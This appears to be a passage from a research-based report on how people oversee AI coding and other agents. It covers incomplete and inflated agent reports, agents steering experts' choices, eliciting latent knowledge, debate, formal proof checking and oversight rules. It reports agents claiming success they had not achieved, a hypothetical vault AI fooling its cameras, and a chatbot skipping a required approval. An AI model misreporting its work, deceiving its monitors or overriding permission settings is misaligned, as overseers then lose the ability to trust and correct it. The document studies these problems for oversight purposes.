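Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. Each claim counts as referring to at most one action, so four claims can refer to no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them accurately describes ten edits. A reader who correctly lists four of the 59 actions scores only 0.13 on the second measure.

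Agents' reports were about as incomplete when the work had gone badly as when it hadn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't treat a fairly full report as a sign that the work needs no correction.

### Reports that resemble the plan

To measure how far agents departed from their plans, the researchers sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated

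divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

Other actions may come in between. In the example, the agent did the planned reading and editing but not the test run, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.36 over the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log.

A third measure, the repair index, is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. The example report mentions an edit and a test run, which are both in the plan, but only the edit is in the log. The index is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

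Reports resembled the agent's plan more than its log in 38.7% of sessions, and the median index of this difference was zero. The index tended to be higher when agents diverged more from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and when they diverged most, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as the report drifting back towards the plan.

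Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so the index cannot be positive. The classification may also contribute, because the researchers sorted plans and reports by their wording but tool calls by tool and command. An agent might plan to update a file, do it with a shell command and accurately report the update. If the method classed the command as executing instead of writing, it would record both a departure from the plan and a report that resembled the plan.

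The researchers do not infer that agents intend to hide anything or that their reports are wrong about outcomes. All the sessions involved coding agents, and 82.9% came from Claude Code. The finding is a good reason to compare an agent's report with the log when the agent has departed from its plan, but it is weak evidence that agents misrepresent such departures.

### How often reports are wrong

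Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports made false claims, by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and accepted only 36% of those claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across all the reports, the model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported. Because the model was so lenient, the researchers treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The hand check does not give a usable rate either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts.

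The hand check found examples of unsupported claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with a command that shows the state of the local files.

Yang and colleagues later calculated a rate from human judgements for the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the record of the work, and a second checked the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. Their accuracy figures for a detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in its test (one in five) were unfaithful. Some of these claims may have been true, since the researchers also counted assertions that went beyond the evidence.

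Most such claims overstate success. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% announced that something was complete or working when the records did not establish it. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, which was the source of the pull request it was supposed to update. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

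Correcting these problems took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time people spent reading and thinking. The set contains only errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtle ones.

A second model can find many of these claims if it can read the logs. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. Their published rates imply that it caught 289 of the 484, with 78 false alarms. When they had the same model check each claim for the patterns they had found, it caught 421, with 42 false alarms. The patterns came from other sessions in the same collection, so the detector might do worse on other kinds of work.

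### What a summary should keep

A developer could fairly object to judging reports by omission alone, since a good summary leaves out most of the steps. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, and few people would read it. Nobody needs to know about every file the agent opened, but reports also leave out things that a reviewer would need.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents' reports omit, using 4,799 questions about the facts, failures, risks and decisions in 37 coding tasks. A model that read only the instructions and the agents' reports scored 52.0%, while the same model scored 92.7% with the full record. On 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the scores were 55.3% and 91.4%, a gap of about 36 points compared with 41 for all questions. Human supervisors might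 have chosen different questions, but the result suggests that the reports omit more than routine detail.

In one task on the web framework Django, the agent discovered that its change carried a risk. On sites with certain custom user accounts, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports did not explain this risk. When the researchers questioned agents directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so a reviewer could probably have learned about the risk by asking, but the reports gave them no reason to ask.

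Mentioning a problem is often not enough. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding only a mention of a missing fact to a report did not improve the scores. Adding evidence from the record raised them about 19 points above the mention alone, although the researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers. Rewriting the reports at the same length, using the full record, raised the scores by about eight points. Reports can therefore become more informative without becoming longer, but a reviewer will still sometimes need the log.

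A summary that a user relies on to make a decision should at least include departures from the plan, assumptions, failed or missing checks, and effects that the user can't reverse. Suppose the video editor's agent reports, "Freed 60 GB by cleaning up old exports." She would probably accept that. She could judge the deletion much better from a slightly longer report: "Permanently deleted `old_exports` (60 GB). The plan was to move it to the external drive, but the copy failed. I assumed the films exist elsewhere and did not check." If the computer delays the deletion until she accepts it, she can still save the client's film.

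The harness could compile some of this from the log, as the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger does when it traces files. The list of irreversible effects would be short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible actions such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, or about one for every five sessions. But the list would be incomplete, because pattern matching can't detect what a script does when it runs.

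They suggest marking any claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log. This would expose "All tests pass" when no tests ran, but not the claim that the service was "deployed and healthy", because a real health check had succeeded on the older version. The summary therefore also has to include the version and conditions that each check covered.

Assumptions are the hardest to recover, because a log records what the agent did but not what it took for granted. The agent has to state them, or a second model has to infer them. Developers could train agents to write fuller reports, but if the evaluator can't compare a report with the work, training may again reward agents for looking good.

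### When the agent also recommends a decision

An accurate report can still shape the reviewer's decision through what it recommends. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They made four decisions about the analysis and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that its preference had been assigned.

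*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that analysts chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions. Coin flips had assigned the agent's preferences, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched them about half the time. Assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined the choice in about 72% of the decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

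The analysts' explanations seldom revealed this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a good argument, and the trial does not show how often experts would accept a bad one. But the results cast doubt on the common safeguard of having approvers write down their reasons for a decision. A manager who reads those reasons may mistake them for an independent opinion when the analyst has only restated the agent's argument.

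Herdağdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure this deference and help experts recognise it. For example, an organisation could have reviewers record a provisional choice before they see the agent's recommendation. If they then changed their minds, the record would at least show when the agent's argument had influenced them.

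## Approving work beyond the reviewer's own understanding

The analysts in Anthropic's trial could follow the agent's arguments, and most programmers who saw the refund error understood it. But a reviewer could not follow some work even with a complete log and unlimited time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explores this problem through a thought experiment about a guarded vault.

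### The guarded vault

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and mechanical devices that the owner can't work out how to use them against a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record next. The owner can't follow most of the action sequences, but she can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Developers train a model to imitate her judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

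One sequence of actions might stop the thief, while another might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted video looks the same in each case, so the owner approves them all. This is partial observation again, but here even seeing every action would not help her.

She could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Better views solve some problems of this kind, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to have many independent sensors, but expect that a sufficiently capable system might get around all of them. They also think it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

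Extra cameras are less useful than they appear because the AI searches through many plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 fools every camera. If the owner picked a plan at random and saw the diamond on every screen, she would have little reason to worry. But an AI that searches ten million plans will find about 100 that fool every camera, and it will choose one of them if those plans produce the best pictures. Adding another camera reduces the number of such plans, but the AI can still choose one if any remain.

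### Asking the AI what happened

If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake has replaced the real one, the predictor must contain information about the swap. This knowledge is latent, meaning the model has it but the video doesn't show it. If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

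Developers could try to get such answers by adding a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and training it to answer questions. They would train it on simple cases in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so that people can supply the right answers. They would then ask the reporter about complicated plans and hope that it still answered truthfully.

Two very different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information, such as what is at each point in space, into the owner's terms, such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that.

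| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, and people can tell | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond gone, and people can tell | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond gone, but the video looks normal | "No" | "Yes" |

The training covers only the first two rows, because people would give the wrong answer in the third. If they also make mistakes in the easier cases, the human simulator scores better, since it reproduces their mistakes. An owner who consults a human simulator learns only what she would have concluded from the video.

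Keeping some cameras secret from the predictor may not help. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center considered showing people the readings from extra sensors before they answer the training questions. The training might then produce a better human simulator that also predicts those readings.

The same ambiguity limits what we can learn from coding agents. When Xu and colleagues asked agents direct questions about the agents' own work, the agents answered most of them correctly, but the researchers could mark the answers only because they had the full record. Both kinds of reporter would do well on such questions, so the result is little evidence of how an agent would answer when nobody can check.

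### Why better training data may not be enough

Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed their ideas through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a case where it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitated the observer would get the answer wrong, so training would discourage that imitation.

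But a reporter that checked all 100 weaknesses would do perfectly. It would still reason as a person would, only more thoroughly, so it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people such facts first. Even assuming the assistants are honest and work well, the researchers think this could fail, because teaching people everything the vault's AI has learned might take far more computing power than training that AI did. They give the example of a program that predicts how a protein folds, which could take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why. If developers don't have enough computing power for the full explanation, people won't learn some of what the AI knows, and a reporter limited to human understanding could miss an attack that depends on that knowledge.

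A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator might give the same reassuring answer too often. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could also fail. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

These arguments show that the failures are possible, but not that they are likely. The researchers looked for worst cases because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level.

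*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can fail to produce an honest agent, meaning one that gives the answers it considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible on its training objective will give the evaluator's answer instead of an honest one. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers, provided that the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training.

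One of their examples is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. If all the engineer's labels are right, the model could have learned to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Nobody can tell which from the model's behaviour until it labels code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second result shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. It also applies only to training that doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide some of the feedback.

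### What an overseer has to know

Christiano had earlier described a more general difficulty, the informed oversight problem. An overseer judges an agent's actions, and her judgements determine its reward. To judge an action well, she needs to know whatever the agent knows that is relevant to whether the action is good. She doesn't need to understand everything about how the agent works, but she may still need to know a great deal.

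A reviewer who is more capable than the agent can still approve work that she should reject. Suppose an experienced novelist judges short stories by a mediocre writing agent that is supposed to produce original work. The agent copies an obscure story it has memorised. The novelist is a far better judge of fiction than the agent, but she has never read that story, so she praises the copy. Even if she could search everything the agent learned from, she might not be able to use that material as effectively as the agent does.

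An overseer who sees all the information the agent sees may still be unable to judge its actions. For example, an agent that defends a computer network might recognise an attack in traffic that means nothing to her. She then can't tell whether the agent's response will block the attack or let it through.

A reviewer may not be able to judge an agent's action by asking how much she would approve of it if it had been her own idea. A person who devises a complicated plan usually knows why it should work, but a reviewer who receives the same plan from an agent gets the steps without the reasons. MONA's overseer faces this difficulty whenever she has to forecast how useful a step will be.

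Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they don't understand. Refusing is safer, but it permanently rules out many things the AI could do for them. It is also a hard rule to apply, since almost any action has some consequences that people understand and others they don't.

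The overseer could look at the agent's reasoning as well as its action. The wiki entry *informed oversight* considers this but objects that she would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised. The vault's designers wanted the AI to answer questions partly so that people would not need to understand this.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Many hopes for human oversight rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 could try the primes in order, but the first one that divides it is the 23rd. If an agent answers "83 and 97", one multiplication confirms it, and we don't need to know how the agent found them. Timetables and delivery routes can be similar. A timetable without clashes may take days to find but only minutes to check.

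The same number can also be hard to check. Suppose an agent designs a lock that opens for anyone who knows two primes, and gives the reviewer only their product, 8,051. The reviewer wants to know whether the agent has kept a way to open the lock. The agent made the number with one multiplication, but the reviewer has to factor it or trust the agent. If the primes are large enough, a computer can multiply them quickly but may have no practical way to recover them from the product. One proposal for a similar puzzle, described in the entry on informed oversight, is to make the agent choose its action in a provably random way, but this doesn't seem to work for very different problems.

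It is also usually easier to check that something exists than to check that it doesn't. One timetable can prove that some gym near Tompkins Square Park has an early class, but ruling out such classes means checking every gym. Safety claims are usually claims that something doesn't exist. To be sure that a program has no hidden fault, or that nobody has tampered with a camera, the reviewer has to rule out every possible fault or trick. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which argues for test sets of solutions with known errors, notes that checking an AI's solution is often difficult even for experts.

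Checking is easier than doing when the agent can supply a short piece of evidence that settles the question without requiring the reviewer to trust the agent. Several proposals would use other models to help produce such evidence.

### Critics, debates and smaller questions

An AI critic reads another model's work and describes possible flaws. The reviewer then has a specific claim to check, which is easier than searching for anything that might be wrong. With the billing program that ignored refunds, a critic would help with the part programmers found hard just by suggesting that they test a refund.

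A critic's failure to object is much weaker evidence, because the critic may be unable to see the flaw either. Critics can also raise false objections, which take time to dismiss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so it is uncertain whether better critics will make up for the added difficulty.

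In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to verify a persuasive model's claims, but may still recognise a contradiction that the opponent points out. In the vault example, one debater would argue that the diamond is safe, while the other would try to explain how the camera could be misleading the owner. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the simple form of debate relies on both sides arguing in earnest. If neither debater mentions the tampering, the owner may hear a convincing argument about something irrelevant.

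A judgement can also be split into smaller and smaller questions until a person can answer each one directly. For the aquarium total, a reviewer could separately check the ticket prices, the family's residency, the cost of the pass and the arithmetic. But small errors add up. If a judgement has 20 parts, and people get each one right 98% of the time with independent errors, they will get all 20 right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Some problems also appear only when the parts are combined, as with the three $90 purchases that were each allowed but together exceeded the daily limit.

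Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered debate and splitting tasks among the ways to train the assistants that would teach people about the vault. They doubted these would be enough even if everything else about the methods worked, because the assistants would still have to give people all the relevant knowledge with a reasonable amount of resources. No one has established that they could.

### How people judge with AI help

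Two recent experiments tested debate with human judges, and one also tested a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. They judged the claims before and after getting help from AI. Some read a debate between two models, while others consulted a single model that argued for one side.

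Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. With the single adviser, results were mixed, and overall accuracy was 1.3 points lower than without help. People with the adviser heard a case for one answer and nobody disputed it, much like the analysts who usually adopted the option their agent favoured.

The experiment also tested AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. They may not be better at reviewing new work, though, because the models may have learned about many of the claims in training, which wouldn't help with a question that nobody has answered yet.

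*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate to try to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human judges gave 38 correct answers out of 92 (41.3%) before the debate and 53 (57.61%) afterwards (*p* = .028). The net gain of 15 could mean that debate corrected 15 wrong answers without changing any right ones, or that it corrected 25 and turned 10 right answers into wrong ones.

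On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. The researchers describe this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0, presumably after a correction for multiple comparisons), so it provides no real support for the claim. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, whereas high confidence did not indicate accuracy with the new interface for checking web-browsing agents.

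Comparing judges before and after the debate also doesn't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of spending more time on the question. A comparison group that thought for longer without a debate, or read neutral background material, would help separate the two.

According to the study's title, weaker AI models did not correct their judgements through debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges, but it tested whether debate produces useful rewards for training, not mainly whether a judge recovers the right answer. It also summarises a comparison of four oversight games from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Debate was the most successful at a fixed gap in ability between the models, but success fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

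In both human experiments, the researchers had to know the right answers to measure accuracy, but the owner of the vault would rely on debate when nobody knows them. The results give some reason to prefer two opposing advisers to one, but we can't tell from them how well people would judge a plan that no human can follow.

### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, an agent can sometimes supply evidence that leaves the reviewer very little to take on trust. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers cover 372 of about 4,000 open problems the model attempted. Hardly anyone could follow the arguments in every field they cover, but OpenAI included versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument (OpenAI,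 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

The result is a formal proof, which Hales (2026) describes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

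Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to accept the theorem. *Lean*, a set of lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes how Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs from untrusted sources. An AI can guess, make mistakes or use methods that nobody understands, because the kernel will reject a proof with an invalid step. The kernel had a bug in 2026, so it can be wrong, but one small program is much easier to examine than millions of lines of mathematics.

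The reviewer still has to confirm that Lean has proved the right thing. The manual for Lean warns that the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

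*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A natural-looking version in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version of the theorem is false.

We would discover that mistake, because the kernel would never accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so the statement holds trivially. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof, but we would learn nothing about Fermat's theorem from it.

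### Checking OpenAI's statements

About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, covering 290 theorems by Xena's count. For about 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but someone who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

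OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A sign error is easy for a human reader to miss, but it would normally stop a formal proof from passing. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, and consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

An expert in Lean can usually confirm quickly that a statement is right, but not always. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry when the post appeared, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. The definitions needed to understand what it proves take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have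 carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. By far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

When the post appeared in November 2026, people had not yet systematically run all the recommended tests on many of OpenAI's papers. The author had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

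Running the check also carries a familiar risk, because someone has to compile the code before the kernel can check the proof, and AI-written code could in theory delete the reviewer's files. When Anthropic asked the author to examine its proof of Fermat's theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox, where it could not affect the rest of the computer. His machine then ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

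The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment, and the tool builds the agent's proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The agent can't substitute an easier theorem, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the original statement expresses what she wants.

### Why most agent tasks have no such statement

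Some software tasks do allow this kind of check. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean and proved a property of the result. For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Even for such a well-defined program, the equation covers only part of the goal. It doesn't require the program to make anything smaller, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The converted program also passed zlib's existing tests, which check other things people want from it.

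A formal statement for the billing task would be short, but its author would have to remember to include refunds. If she left them out, Lean could still prove that the faulty program satisfied her statement. The shop owner who wanted payment retries would have the same problem if nobody thought to include them.

In other tasks, the goal depends on facts outside the computer. A proof could establish that the SmartVault's software never opens the door while an alarm is active, but not that the alarm goes off whenever a thief is present, because that depends on physical sensors that the thief or the AI might have tampered with. The video editor wants to keep every file she still needs, but nothing on her drive shows that a client has not yet collected a film.

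People also settle on some standards only after they see the result, as happened with the tuna recipes. An email to a professor has to be polite and include the right context, but a formal definition of "polite" or "the right context" would be harder to check than the email.

People may still be able to state part of the goal exactly. For example, a program can enforce a daily spending limit of $250. The editor could also require that the agent delete a file only if an identical copy exists on her backup drive. That rule would have protected the client's film without anyone defining which files she needs. It would also stop the agent from deleting old exports she doesn't need, so she would have to back them up first or approve their deletion herself.

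## What guidance and law say an approver should be shown

A rule about backup copies could protect most of the video editor's files, but she would still have to approve some deletions. Official documents give a fair amount of advice on when an agent should ask for approval, but much less on what the request should contain.

### An open question in 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) is an early set of proposals from OpenAI. It describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company running the agent could have prevented this by requiring approval for purchases.

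Shavit and colleagues recommend human approval for decisions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large irreversible payment. They note that users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and that people who must approve many actions have little time for each. They list how to provide that context as an open question. They also ask how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", and mention minimum review times as one possibility.

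For less serious actions, they suggest a ledger that the user can read afterwards, which doesn't slow the agent down. Actions that users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. They think the agent's written reasoning could help users notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, but warn that models do not always rely on that reasoning. Asking the agent to explain itself later is likely to produce an invented explanation.

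They also propose default assumptions for when the user's goal is unclear, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". An assistant that followed this default would not have proposed the $25 lounge pass in Yan's study.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding but covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, while one that tidies a laptop or writes ordinary code generally would not. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement, such as adding an approver, does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

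Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article requires more than a person's presence, but it doesn't specify what an approval request must show, which leaves room for dispute. Suppose a recruiter sees only an applicant's score and a button to override it. The employer could argue that the recruiter is able to overrule the system, and a regulator could reply that nobody can interpret a bare score correctly.

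Article 14 requires at least two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article does not say what they must be shown.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

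More detailed rules may come from technical standards, because the law presumes that systems meeting the EU's official standards comply with the matching requirements. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the only published standard concerned quality management. The European Commission explains which systems are high-risk in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and says that guidelines on the requirements themselves will follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

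### Singapore's and Amazon's advice

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It says organisations should keep each request short and clear, without long logs, and include facts such as the action's risk or a confidence score. Reviewers should be able to edit a complex plan, and may have to write a justification before they decide on a high-risk action. If nobody is available to review a request, the system should refuse it.

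As an example of a clear request, IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complicated commands. One command copies a database into a compressed backup file with today's date in its name. CodeBuddy describes this in plain language and adds that "this is a read-only operation".

The command leaves the database unchanged, but it also writes a file. If someone has already made a backup that day, the command will normally overwrite it. This happens even if the user mistypes the password, and the new backup then contains no data. The explanation is much easier to read than the command, but a reviewer who relied on the explanation would miss this risk.

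Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the most direct advice on what to show an approver. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that showing reviewers only the proposed action makes review "a formality". It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences, with the key factors highlighted so that reviewers don't have to search raw logs. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives a slightly different list of what to show.

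| Guidance or law | Binding? | What the reviewer should get |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | No | Enough context, with the details left open |
| Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | The ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system |
| IMDA | No | A short request with the risk made clear |
| AWS, security advice | No | Action, reasoning, data sources and potential consequences |
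| AWS, reliability advice | No | Action, reasoning, impact assessment and execution history |

Neither IMDA nor AWS lists the user's original instruction. The execution history might contain it, but a reviewer such as the IT administrator would have to look for it. Without the instruction, a reviewer who knows exactly what an action will do may still not know whether anyone wanted it.

AWS's advice to show the agent's reasoning is also questionable. IMDA warns, as Shavit and colleagues did, that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Even faithful reasoning can influence a reviewer too much, as it did in the trial where analysts usually chose the option their agent favoured.

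Some of Amazon's tools supply less information than its guidance recommends. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has a confirmation feature that sends the developer's application a function's name and parameters for a reviewer to approve or reject. If the developer displays only those, the reviewer sees the proposed action without the context that Amazon's guidance says a meaningful review needs.

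AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because text planted by an attacker could cause a language model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. It also advises against letting users approve all future operations of one type, because this removes human oversight of those operations.

### Permission systems that do not ask

A well-designed approval request doesn't help if the agent never sends it. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat and agent modes. They set an email tool in Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created a draft without asking. The browser's console showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

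An email draft is harmless and easy to delete, and the inference may have been right. But the setting was misleading, and users could turn off this automatic approval only by blocking the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which uses a remote browser. The agent used Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required in ordinary chat mode.

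Ordinary ChatGPT, by contrast, asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant approval in advance. Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, which was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or automated decisions that users can't easily see or control.

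The 21 research proposals in their survey usually address different concerns. Twelve try to make permissions easier to set, for example by letting users write them in ordinary language. Eleven express permissions in a precise, formal way. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which an ordinary program or the user, rather than an AI model, judges compliance. No proposal fully combines all three.

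For example, a shop owner might write "keep customers who bought something recently". A precise rule would have to replace "recently" with a date, and a program could then block any deletion that broke the rule. Michael and Roesner think such a combination is achievable because existing systems already combine some of these features. The owner would still have to check that the date matched what she meant.

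Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Commercial agents generally do better, although Claude Cowork didn't let users permanently revoke access to a folder within the app. Michael and Roesner chose influential and recent proposals, so their counts don't describe the whole field. The products may also have changed since the two tested them.

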